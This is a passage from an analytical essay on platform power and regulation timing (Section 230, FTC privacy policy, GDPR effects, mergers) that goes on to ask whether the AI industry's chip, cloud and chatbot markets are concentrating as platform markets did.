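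Other researchers have changed the ranking themselves. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing contempt for the other party or for democratic rules (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). They tested it on 1,256 users of X before the 2024 election. When the extension moved these posts far down the feed for a week, participants rated supporters of the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale. Another group saw more of these posts and became 2.5 degrees colder. Each change is about as large as three years of change in American attitudes, though nobody knows how long it would last. Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five alternative algorithms on 9,386 people across three platforms for six months, and also reduced polarization (*The Prosocial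 Ranking Challenge*, 2026).

Small shifts could matter in a close election. Suppose a fifth of voters use a network, and its owner changes the ranking and this moves one in a hundred of those users from one candidate to the other. That would shift 0.2 percent of all votes and change the gap between the candidates by 0.4 percentage points, which is more than Joe Biden's winning margin of less than 0.3 points in Georgia in 2020. But none of these experiments has shown that a ranking algorithm changes how people vote, and other owners, broadcasters and campaigns would be pushing voters in other directions at the same time.

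### The Arab Spring and the case for dispersal

The Arab Spring is the best-known case of the internet giving power to people who lacked it. In December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. A relative filmed the protest that followed and posted it on Facebook, and Al Jazeera broadcast it to people who weren't online. Tunisia's president fled four weeks later. In Egypt, Wael Ghonim, a Google employee, helped run a Facebook page in memory of a young man police had beaten to death. The page called for protests on 25 January 2011, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

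Social media clearly helped people organise, but it is much harder to show that the uprisings would have failed without it. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found no causal studies of political participation in authoritarian countries in Africa or the Middle East. The evidence from elsewhere is better. When Facebook added a new language, protests increased in countries where people speak it. In Malaysia, high-speed internet helped end a ruling coalition's 40-year hold on power.

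Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 with maps of 3G coverage, the first mobile networks fast enough for browsing and video. Because networks reached some regions years before others, the researchers could compare changes in opinion between regions of the same country. They also used the frequency of lightning, which damages equipment and slows the spread of networks but has no obvious connection with politics.

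In an average region, 39 percent of the population gained 3G access during the decade, which reduced confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent. Much of the change seems to reflect what people learned. Corruption scandals raised perceived corruption more in regions with 3G than in regions without it, and in the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark, 3G made governments more popular. Confidence fell more where the government controlled newspapers and television. A fall in trust can therefore be a sign that voters are better informed, although reviews of the research often count it as damage to democracy.

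New political parties gained as well. Guriev and colleagues found that across 102 elections in 33 European democracies, the expansion of 3G reduced governing parties' vote share by an average of 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while Green parties and other non-populist opposition parties gained nothing. Supporters of open competition can welcome the end of safe majorities, but only some challengers benefited. The researchers could not test how much false stories contributed to these shifts.

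Older media owners lost power too. American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to about $9 billion in 2020, according to Pew Research Center estimates. An activist with a phone can now reach an audience without an editor's approval. Millions of people gained this power to speak, but much of the advertising went to Google and Meta, so a few companies collected the income from those people's attention.

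### How states took back control

In January 2011 Mubarak's government cut off nearly all of Egypt's internet for five days, and the crowds kept growing. Other governments have since become much more practised at shutting down the internet. The digital-rights group Access Now counted 296 deliberate shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Shutdowns are still risky for governments, because they anger people who had no interest in politics. In September 2025 Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms, and the prime minister resigned within a week after huge protests against the ban and corruption. Some of the protesters then used the chat service Discord to discuss who should lead an interim government.

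Censorship can be more effective than a shutdown because people keep their maps, games and messages. Guriev and colleagues found that in countries that censor the internet, 3G brought more people online but did not reduce confidence in government. A country can move from an open internet to a censored one, as Russia did. Alexei Navalny became its leading opposition figure through online campaigning, as Guriev told The Moscow Times (2020), and he used a 2017 YouTube film to accuse the prime minister of corruption. Russia blocked most foreign social media in 2022 after invading Ukraine, and Navalny died in an Arctic prison in 2024.

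Platforms let dissidents find each other, but the records they keep on users can also help governments identify those dissidents. In 2019, American prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with spying for Saudi Arabia, alleging that one of them had looked up personal data on more than 6,000 accounts. A jury convicted the other in 2022.

Leahy was right that the hopes of the Arab Spring mostly failed. The Egyptian army took power in 2013, and Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021. But soldiers, police and presidents did most of the damage, and a lack of rules for internet companies doesn't explain it. Stricter laws on platforms would have given those governments another tool for control.

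### Whether unused power matters

The evidence that platform companies could influence politics is much stronger than the evidence that they have changed its course. They can ban a president from their platforms, reorder what hundreds of millions of people read and outspend other industries on lobbying in Brussels. In experiments, changing people's feeds has shifted their opinions by between zero and a few percentage points. The larger effects of 3G came from internet access as a whole, which no single company controlled.

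On the republican view of freedom in political philosophy, merely having a capacity like this is a wrong. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies this view to social media algorithms. It uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, on which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. A slave whose kind master never gives orders is still unfree, because the master could start giving them at any time and the slave has to stay on good terms with him. Similarly, a politician who depends on X for an audience may avoid criticising Musk even though he has never threatened her. An experiment that measures users' opinions would not detect this.

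Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, philosophers who define freedom as the absence of interference, reply that a power reduces people's freedom only to the extent that its owner is likely to use it. On their view, the weak evidence that platforms' power has had actual effects is reassuring, though Musk's treatment of his own posts is a reason to think some owners will use their power.

Even by Pettit's standard, the companies' power is incomplete, because they can't always act with impunity. Users and advertisers can leave, and European regulators can impose fines, as they did on X. American law gives owners more freedom, because the Supreme Court indicated in 2024 that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to show. Hamilton wants people to be able to hold algorithms and their developers to account, but doubts that national governments can do this alone when companies operate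 across borders.

By the same test, a government minister who can block a network or choose its owner without answering to a court or parliament also has arbitrary power, so moving control from Musk to such a minister would leave users no freer. The evidence supports the outcome step of the argument if it means that platforms concentrated a capacity to influence politics in a few companies, but not if it means that those companies now decide political outcomes.

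## Whether earlier rules would have led to a different outcome

The argument's cause and timing steps both depend on what would have happened under different rules. Supporters believe that stricter rules would have kept a few companies from becoming so powerful, and that governments had to adopt those rules early. Zuboff makes the strongest claim about the cause, writing that the liberal democracies never worked out how to govern the early web and that this left "a void where democracy should be". But American officials did make several important decisions about the internet and explained their reasons at the time, so we can compare what they knew with what they would have needed to know to write a better rule.

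### Section 230

In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A service that removed nothing would have been safer. In the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Section 230*, Christopher Cox, who was a Republican congressman at the time of the ruling, calls this a perverse incentive. He and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote the law known as Section 230 so that a service could remove offensive posts without becoming liable for the ones it missed. According to the digital-rights group EFF, they also worried about the future of free speech online.

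The lawmakers who passed Section 230 in 1996 can't have been thinking of Google or Facebook, because neither company existed. In Techdirt's *Reflections On Section 230's Past, Present, And Future On Its 30th Anniversary* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman recalls that the internet industry was small and paid little attention to Section 230. Its executives were more worried that another part of the same act would send them to prison for what their users posted. The scope of Section 230's protection became clearer in November 1997, when an appeals court ruled that AOL was not liable for false posts about a man, even though he had told the company about them.

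A narrower law was possible, and Congress adopted one for copyright in 1998. Online services keep their protection from copyright claims only if they remove infringing material after a complaint. YouTube still became the largest video site under this stricter rule. After the media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion in 2007, YouTube's owner, Google, spent more than $100 million on software that recognises copyrighted material, which few start-ups could have afforded. Stricter liability for other kinds of posts might have reduced some harms, but it probably wouldn't have prevented concentration and could have increased it.

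### The 1997 framework

In July 1997 the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which asked governments to take a "non-regulatory, market-oriented approach". Ira Magaziner, the presidential adviser in charge, described it as a government commitment not to act, according to a law firm's newsletter, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997). Clinton also told federal agencies to encourage industry to regulate itself, in a directive published in the White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997). This approach became known as light-touch regulation, in which governments write few rules in advance, rely on self-regulation, and act only after someone has shown harm.

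The officials' main reason was that they thought technology was changing at "break-neck speed" and most rules would be out of date before they took effect. The Canadian member of parliament who questioned Leahy in 2025 used almost the same phrase to suggest that governments had been too slow. Clinton's officials also wanted to act early to prevent rules. They argued that countries should agree to keep the internet free of tariffs "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs".

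The officials expected online commerce to reach tens of billions of dollars by 2000, with widespread competition, and worried mainly about taxes, censorship and conflicting national laws. An essay for the Social Science Research Council blames the platforms' business model for the spread of disinformation, but still calls the policy sensible for its time. The officials also wrote that if industry failed to protect privacy, "we will reevaluate this policy".

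### The privacy law that Congress did not pass

The FTC soon had evidence that industry was failing to protect privacy. In 1998 it found that 92 percent of the commercial websites it sampled collected personal information, but only 14 percent disclosed anything about what they did with it. It asked Congress to protect children, which Congress did that year, but it gave industry more time to protect adults, and did so again in 1999.

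The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) reported that 88 percent of sites posted some kind of disclosure. A company can disclose that it shares everything it collects, so the FTC also checked for four practices: telling users what the site collects, giving them a choice about further uses, letting them see and correct their data, and keeping it secure. Only 20 percent of the sites that collected personal information followed all four even in part, and only 8 percent of sites displayed a seal from a self-regulatory privacy programme. In May 2000 the FTC asked Congress to require commercial websites that collect personal information from consumers to follow all four practices.

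The vote was 3 to 2, according to Mondaq. One of the two opponents called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and its change of position unwarranted (Swindle, in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*).

The usual account is that the attacks of 11 September 2001 stopped Congress from passing an internet privacy law. Peter Swire, who was Clinton's chief counsellor for privacy, supports this account in *The Second Wave of Global Privacy Protection*. He writes that Congress was considering many internet privacy bills in 2001, and that passing one seemed "a distinct possibility". After the attacks, lawmakers wanted agencies to share more personal data and lost interest in limiting what companies did with it.

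The law might have failed anyway. President Bush's new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, had been preparing his own privacy agenda since June 2001 (CBS News, 2001). Three weeks after the attacks, Muris declined to support a general law (Muris, 2001, *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*). He said that a recent financial privacy law had produced "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices", that it made little sense to regulate online data more strictly than offline data, and that nobody had good figures on the costs. He wanted to enforce existing laws first, and he said national security was outside the FTC's work. Swire also admits that the Clinton administration had not been ready to support a general privacy law in 2000.

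### What happened to the voluntary codes

Swire writes that many of the industry's self-regulatory efforts lost their energy once the threat of legislation had gone. A company that limits its use of data gives up revenue, while its competitors can carry on as before. According to Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked*, some of Muris's fellow commissioners similarly argued when he announced his policy that without a law he would penalise the companies that already protected privacy.

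Muris had hoped technology would help. He praised P3P, which let websites publish privacy policies that browsers could read, so people could set their preferences once and avoid sites that did not meet them. But nobody made sure the policies were correct. In 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University checked 33,139 websites that used a short form of P3P and found errors on about a third.

Privacy seals did no better. The economist Benjamin Edelman found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) that sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known programme, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe did not check applicants strictly enough to keep them out. The seals therefore did not even provide the kind of quality guarantee that Akerlof described.

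### Whether a privacy law would have stopped Google

In a 1998 paper, Google's founders warned that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers over users. Google first earned most of its money by licensing its search engine to other websites, but under pressure from investors it turned to the advertising business that Zuboff describes. It launched AdWords, which lets businesses buy advertisements beside search results, in October 2000, five months after the FTC asked for a law. The FTC couldn't have known what Google would become, and relying on the founders' earlier views would have been unwise.

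The FTC's proposal would have required websites to give people a choice before using their personal information for a new purpose, such as marketing. This comes close to a limit on what Zuboff calls behavioral surplus. But the proposal covered only information that identified a person, so it might not have covered a record of searches linked to a number in someone's browser. Google also didn't need anyone's history to sell its most valuable advertisements, because a search such as "cheap flights to Rome" was enough to choose which advertisement to show. The proposal would probably have limited tracking across websites, which became important later, more than it limited search advertising.

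### Instagram and WhatsApp

Regulators could already challenge mergers that reduce competition, so they did not need a new law to block Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Instagram had about 30 million users and no revenue when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2012. To block the deal, the FTC would have had to persuade a court that such a small company was likely to become a serious competitor.

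The FTC did have some evidence that Facebook wanted to buy Instagram partly to neutralise a potential competitor. In an email from February 2012, Zuckerberg agreed that this was one reason to buy companies like Instagram, though he wrote again within the hour to say he had not meant to suggest preventing competition. When a congressional committee published the emails in 2020, Zuckerberg replied that the FTC had seen them in 2012 and had still voted unanimously not to challenge the purchase.

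WhatsApp was a stronger case, with about 450 million users and a price of $19 billion in 2014. Yet European authorities, which had a reputation for being stricter, made the same decisions as the FTC. Britain cleared the Instagram deal, and the European Commission cleared the WhatsApp deal. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it about whether Facebook could match users' accounts on the two services, but said that accurate information would not have changed its decision.

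These purchases are the best evidence for the causal step in the argument, because a different decision would have left the companies separate. But they are better evidence of cautious enforcement than of missing rules.

### The case for light-touch regulation

Supporters of light-touch regulation think that American officials got most of these decisions right. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that governments should intervene only when someone can show serious harm. People don't notice the absence of products that rules prevented, so officials tend to underestimate the harm strict rules do. A regulator in 1996 could have listed the dangers of letting strangers publish online, but not the benefits of Wikipedia, online maps or free video lessons. The surveys by Brynjolfsson and his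 co-authors found that people now put a high value on many of these services.

In *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), the law professor Anupam Chander explains how the law could have had this effect. He imagines investors in 2005 considering a start-up that lets people share photos and videos. If a court could hold the start-up responsible for everything its users post, a $100 million investment could disappear in damages and legal fees. He argues that American law deliberately removed much of that risk, while strict copyright, privacy or liability rules held back start-ups in Europe and Asia. Google and Yahoo kept their search servers outside Japan because they feared that Japanese copyright law made search engines illegal. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Otherwise Objectionable episode 6*, the narrator reports Chander's view that Facebook could not have been invented in London.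 Chander, whose research Google partly funded, accepts that this approach left Americans with weaker privacy and fewer legal remedies.

Politicians have applied this history to AI. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told a hearing in May 2025 that the Clinton administration's approach to the internet had helped the American economy pull far ahead of Europe's. Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He complained that European privacy law burdened small firms with endless legal costs. He suggested that when a large, established company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether those rules would benefit the public or the company.

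Supporters of this view can point to large differences between the United States and Europe. Twenty of the world's 25 most valuable companies are American and one is from the European Union, according to Jamison's *Europe’s Tech Strategy* (2025). EPICENTER's *Europe’s TechReg Paradox* (2025) reports that information and communication services added six times as much to growth in the United States as in the EU between 2000 and 2019.

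Chander and Zuboff both think that permissive American law helped a few companies grow enormous, which is close to the argument's cause step. They disagree about whether the benefits outweighed the harms. Someone who credits light-touch regulation with creating Google and Facebook can't easily deny that it also contributed to their power.

### Comparisons with Europe and China

The best-known reply to Chander also weakens the cause step. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, accepts that Europe is far behind. It has less than 4 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, compared with 73 percent for the United States (Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*). But she doesn't think strict digital rules are the main reason. When Amazon began selling books online, it could sell English-language books across the whole United States,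 while a European bookseller faced many languages and national laws. Bradford also points to Europe's smaller capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, rigid labour markets and less welcoming immigration policy. If she is right, American platforms would probably have grown large under stricter rules too.

Other researchers list similar causes, but it is hard to know which came first. PYMNTS's *Why Europe Must End Its 30-Year Digital Winter* suggests that Europe's shortage of venture capital may be a result of having few promising start-ups. It cites a Swedish investor who backed the Chinese company Alibaba at an early stage, which shows that European capital was available for a good idea. Similarly, a weak industry may lead to strict rules as well as result from them, because a country with no large technology companies has less to lose from regulation.

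Europe offers a more direct test of whether weak rules caused Google's dominance. The EU has had a general privacy law since 1995, yet Google's share of searches has been above 90 percent in most European countries since 2008, higher than in the United States. Europe's stronger rules did not prevent this dominance, but European authorities rarely imposed large fines in those years, and Google had already grown large in the United States before it won over most of Europe. Nobody has observed what happens when every major market enforces strict rules from the start.

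China is even harder to interpret because it had stricter rules than the United States in some areas, weaker rules in others, and protection from foreign competition as well. In *The Battle for the Soul of the Digital Economy* (Groupe d'études géopolitiques, 2023), Bradford describes a Chinese model in which the state uses technology for censorship, surveillance and propaganda. Alibaba and Tencent became some of the world's largest platforms despite strict control of speech. But the government also blocked Facebook and other foreign competitors, and for many years it did little to limit how Chinese companies collected data or treated smaller rivals.

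Even a full explanation of why the companies are American would not show which policy was better for the public. An essay in PubAffairs Bruxelles points out that people around the world can use these companies' services and buy their shares. A Belgian can use Google Maps while having more legal protection than an American.

### What happened after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is easier to study because economists could compare the market just before and after it took effect in May 2018. The law requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue.

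Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg examined more than 27,000 websites for *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). Most websites use outside companies, called vendors, to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos. Soon after the GDPR took effect, websites were using 15 percent fewer vendors. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and a standard index of concentration rose by 17 percent. The index adds up the squares of the companies' market shares, so it rises when a large company takes share from a smaller one. Google and Facebook gained the most in relative terms, perhaps because websites trusted them to comply with the law.

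*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and her co-authors, found a larger effect on apps. It followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019 and concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and halved the number of new apps. The paper's economic model predicts that consumer surplus from apps will be about a third lower in the long run.

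Defenders of the GDPR point out that much of the change Johnson and colleagues measured had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising vendors. Many of the lost apps had hardly any users, and Google was clearing out low-quality apps during the same period. Some apps may have existed mainly to collect data, so losing them was one of the law's aims. Janssen and her co-authors reply that developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so when half as many new apps appear, some that would have become popular are lost.

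Both studies support Vance's complaint that privacy rules can favour large companies. They are weaker evidence about what a privacy law would have done in 2001, when Google had neither the large legal teams nor the established lead over smaller vendors that it and Facebook had by 2018.

Evidence of such costs does not show that every rule harms innovation. Nick Clegg, who led Meta's policy work until 2025, told Thought Economics that it was "ludicrous" to think so, though he also warned against rules made by politicians who don't understand the technology.

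### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why rules are difficult to time. Governments can change a technology easily while it is new, but they don't yet know what effects it will have. By the time they know, businesses and users depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which considered dust from unsurfaced roads the most serious problem.

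American regulators made a similar mistake with instant messaging. In January 2001 the Federal Communications Commission approved AOL's merger with the media company Time Warner on the condition that AOL not add video to its messaging service until users could exchange messages with people on rival services. The commission feared that network effects would give AOL permanent control of the market. It dropped the condition in 2003, after competitors had gained ground, and AOL closed the service in 2017. The theory was reasonable, but the regulators applied it to the wrong company, and no regulator set a similar condition when Facebook bought WhatsApp.

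Because predictions are so often wrong, Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to reverse and ways of finding mistakes quickly. He did not conclude that governments should always regulate early.

### When it pays to act early

A simple calculation shows what the timing step requires. Suppose that a new technology may cause a harm of 10, with probability p. An early rule costs 2 and prevents the harm completely. If the government waits, it can still remove a share r of the harm later at no extra cost. The expected loss from waiting is then 10 × p × (1 − r), and acting early pays if

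10 × p × (1 − r) > 2

If later correction removes 30 percent of the harm, r is 0.3 and the early rule is better than waiting when p is above 0.29. If later correction removes 80 percent, the expected loss from waiting is 2 × p. That is at most 2, so the early rule is never better than waiting, even if the harm is certain.

Early rules can also miss their target, as the condition on AOL did. If a rule has only a 50 percent chance of working, it saves half as much on average, and with r at 0.3 it is worth adopting only when p is above 0.57. People who judge the officials of 2000 today easily set p close to 1 because they know, as the officials did not, that the platforms became dominant.

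The value of r seems to differ widely between the harms critics attribute to platforms. Companies can change how they rank posts within a day. Data collection can also change late. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and many users refused (Vanian, 2021, *How digital surveillance thrived in the 20 years since 9/11*). Meta expected the change to cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. Even Section 230 can be revised, and Techdirt lists two laws, from 2018 and 2025, in which Congress narrowed it. Mergers are much harder to undo, because after a few years the companies share staff, software and customers.

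Politics can keep r low even when the technical change would be easy. Apple needed only a software update to limit tracking, but when Bradford was writing in 2024, the United States still had no general privacy law, 24 years after the FTC asked for one. An industry that is easy to regulate while it is small may later have the money to resist regulation.

The same calculation supports Collingridge's advice. Suppose a government requires companies only to keep records and show them to independent researchers, at a cost of 0.2. This prevents no harm directly, but regulators notice problems sooner, and r rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The expected loss falls from 7 × p to 5 × p, so the requirement is worth its cost whenever p is above 0.1. A government that considers a serious harm possible but unlikely could therefore have good reason to require this openness early and leave stricter rules until it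 knows more.

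## Whether the AI market concentrates as platform markets did

Early rules are most useful in a market where a few companies are likely to gain lasting control. Parts of the AI industry fit this description much better than others. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, describe the industry as a stack, with each layer depending on those below. Roughly, chips are at the bottom, then come the cloud companies that rent out computers that use them, then frontier models, and then the applications that people and businesses use. ChatGPT, for example, is an application that runs on OpenAI's models, which run mostly on Nvidia's chips, largely in data centres that other companies own.

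### Chips and cloud computing

The lower layers of the AI market were already concentrated when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips most companies use to train and run AI. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia had sales of $130 billion and kept about 75 percent of that after production costs. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces.

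Nvidia got ahead because its designs are hard to match, though a network effect helps keep it ahead. Programmers have written software for Nvidia's CUDA system since 2007, and a company that buys other chips has to adapt that software. Nvidia's strongest challengers are also some of its largest customers. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designed itself, and Amazon and Microsoft have their own chips too. If these challengers succeed, Nvidia will lose market power to three companies that already lead in cloud computing.

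Those three received more than 60 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in July 2025 that fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers changed provider in a year, partly because providers charge customers to move data out and build incompatible systems. The chip and cloud layers would therefore be concentrated even if chatbots had nothing in common with social networks.

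### What it costs to serve another user

A company that sells a frontier model pays a large fixed cost to train it and a further cost each time someone uses it. If training costs F, q people use the model, and serving each of them costs c, the average cost per user is

F/q + c

Suppose F is $1 billion, as for the search engine described earlier. The fixed cost per user is then $10 with 100 million users and $1 with a billion. If serving each user costs another $20, the total cost per user falls only from $30 to $21, so a company with a tenth of the leader's users has costs per user about 43 percent higher. If serving a user is nearly free, as it is for a social network, the total cost per user falls about tenfold, and the smaller company has little chance of matching the leader's costs.

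Chatbots are expensive to run. Azoulay and colleagues cite an informal estimate that operating ChatGPT cost more each week than OpenAI had spent training GPT-4. But the cost of producing a given amount of text is falling quickly. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI reduced it by 92 percent in less than 20 months. If c fell from $20 to $2 in the example, the smaller company's average cost would be $12, four times the larger company's $3. Cheaper computing could therefore make the economics of AI more like those of social media, unless people respond by giving AI longer and harder tasks.

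Training costs have moved in the other direction. Spending on computing power for frontier models grew about threefold a year over 15 years. Suppose training a competitive model costs $3 billion a year, and the industry has $30 billion left for training after paying to serve its customers. That is enough for ten companies. If training costs triple each year while the money available doubles, there is enough for six companies a year later and four the year after. Korinek and Vipra call this a growing force towards natural monopoly, meaning a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. They add that the AI market is also growing, and that nobody knows whether revenue or costs will grow faster.

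### Who has the users

ChatGPT has grown faster than any large social network did. It reached a billion weekly users in less than four years, while Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

Estimates of ChatGPT's market share vary widely. Similarweb, which measures web traffic, gave ChatGPT 55.7 percent of visits to generative AI websites in October 2026, Gemini 24.2 percent and Anthropic's Claude 11.5 percent (林, *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*, 2026). Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at 46.4 percent at the end of May, the first time it had fallen below half (Hale, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, 2026). Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81 percent of website and app sessions across six chatbots in September (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More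 Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026).

These figures can all be right, because they measure different things. Sensor Tower's shares closely match its user counts. Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026) gives those counts as 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day and Gemini once a month apparently counts once for each in Sensor Tower's data. Graphite counts every session, so the same person adds far more to ChatGPT's total. Many people seem to have tried a second chatbot without making it a habit.

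Similarweb's figures give the chatbot market a concentration index (the sum of squared market shares) of about 3,800. American merger guidelines treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The chatbot market is still much less concentrated than American search was in 2020, when Google's share gave an index of about 8,000.

### Business customers and changes of leader

Businesses have switched suppliers more readily than consumers have. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products based on OpenAI's models, together had 69 percent of the market for generative AI. Two years later, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 40 percent of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, so it has an interest in the result. In August 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*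 (Kitson 2026) reported a shift back towards OpenAI in data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards to American companies.

No company has kept a clear lead in quality either. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. A little over a year later, 16 laboratories had better models than the original GPT-4. Anthropic and Google had each held first place for a while in a ranking based on people's choices between two models' answers. By November 2024 OpenAI was back on top, but people would have preferred its answer to Google's only about 55 percent of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leading on 3 December 2026.

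Google's share of American searches kept rising for more than a decade, while OpenAI lost its dominance among business customers within two years. But the leading AI companies are still mostly the same. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantial sellers of closed models.

### Network effects and learning from use

Chatbots mostly lack the network effect that helped the largest social networks grow, since a person gains little when someone else joins ChatGPT.

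Learning from use is more likely to matter, because companies can train models on users' questions and corrections. Korinek and Vipra accept that this feedback exists but say it isn't the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a company with less data can catch up if each addition of data helps less than the one before, as it did in Bing's records. Azoulay and colleagues think it is too early to say whether feedback from users will favour the largest companies.

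Data that companies collected for other purposes may be a greater advantage. Google and Meta can train on material from YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and xAI can use posts from X. Meanwhile, 79 percent of American news sites have blocked the software OpenAI uses to collect text. The first AI labs gathered much of the web before website owners objected, and later entrants may have to pay for the same material or do without it.

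### Defaults and memory

Google has the same advantage from defaults in AI that it had in search. It has built Gemini into its search engine, Chrome browser, office software and Android, so people come across it without looking for it. The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, about ten weeks after ChatGPT did. That total excludes AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google's search engine, which also has more than a billion users. In January 2026 Apple agreed to base new versions of its own AI on Gemini. The court order in the search case stops Google from making such contracts exclusive, but Google can still promote Gemini in its own products.

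Gemini has gained less from this than the history of search would suggest. Its share of web traffic rose from 13.6 percent in October 2025 to about 27.8 percent in May 2026, then slipped to 24.2 percent. Over the same year Claude went from 2.3 to 11.5 percent, though Anthropic has no phone operating system or search engine to promote it. Web traffic understates Google's strength because it doesn't count use on Android phones.

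Chatbots may also keep users by storing information about them. ChatGPT has been able to draw on people's past conversations since 2025, so someone who leaves has to explain their job, health or writing style again to a new assistant. This lock-in is weaker than that of a network of friends, because a chatbot's memory is mostly text, which a user can copy in a few minutes, and Anthropic offers a way to import it from ChatGPT. Switching is harder for businesses that have connected a model to their files and built their routines around it. Monthly subscriptions are another obstacle, since few people want to pay for two chatbots. Korinek and Vipra suggest that services offering several companies' models for one fee could help.

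### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. By June, an average of about 17 percent of ChatGPT's active users were seeing them, according to Monavista Daily. Anthropic promised in February to keep Claude free of advertising.

Advertising could make chatbots more like platforms. A new company can undercut a chatbot that depends on subscriptions, but not one that is free to users, as search engines are. OpenAI already has many of the users that search advertisers want to reach. According to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), the company told the newsletter Big Technology that ChatGPT handles about 20 percent as many search-like queries as Google. OpenAI counts every question for which ChatGPT looks something up on the web, so the figure doesn't measure how many searches Google has lost.

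Unlike social networks, AI companies have so far had a reason not to maximise engagement, because computing is expensive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that the company did not want to design for engagement, partly because chips were so scarce. Suppose an answer costs 1 cent to produce and brings in half a cent from advertising. The company loses half a cent on each question from a free user. If the cost falls to a tenth of a cent, each question earns a profit, and the company has the same reason as Facebook to maximise engagement.

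### Partnerships and acquisitions

Facebook bought Instagram and WhatsApp outright, but large technology companies have more often bought shares in AI laboratories or hired their staff. Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024 and was its exclusive cloud provider, while Google and Amazon invested in Anthropic. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.AI. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, which designs competing chips, and hired its founder.

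Competition authorities noticed these deals early. The CMA warned in 2024 that companies controlling chips, computing or data could restrict rivals' access to them, that established companies could use their hold on customers to distort the market, and that partnerships could extend their dominance. That July, it issued a joint statement of concern with the US and EU authorities. In January 2025, FTC staff reported that cloud companies investing in AI laboratories had received shares in the laboratories or their revenue, and sometimes confidential technical information. The laboratories had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services.

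The authorities then did little to stop the deals. The CMA treated Microsoft's agreement with Inflection as a merger but cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. In March 2025 it decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

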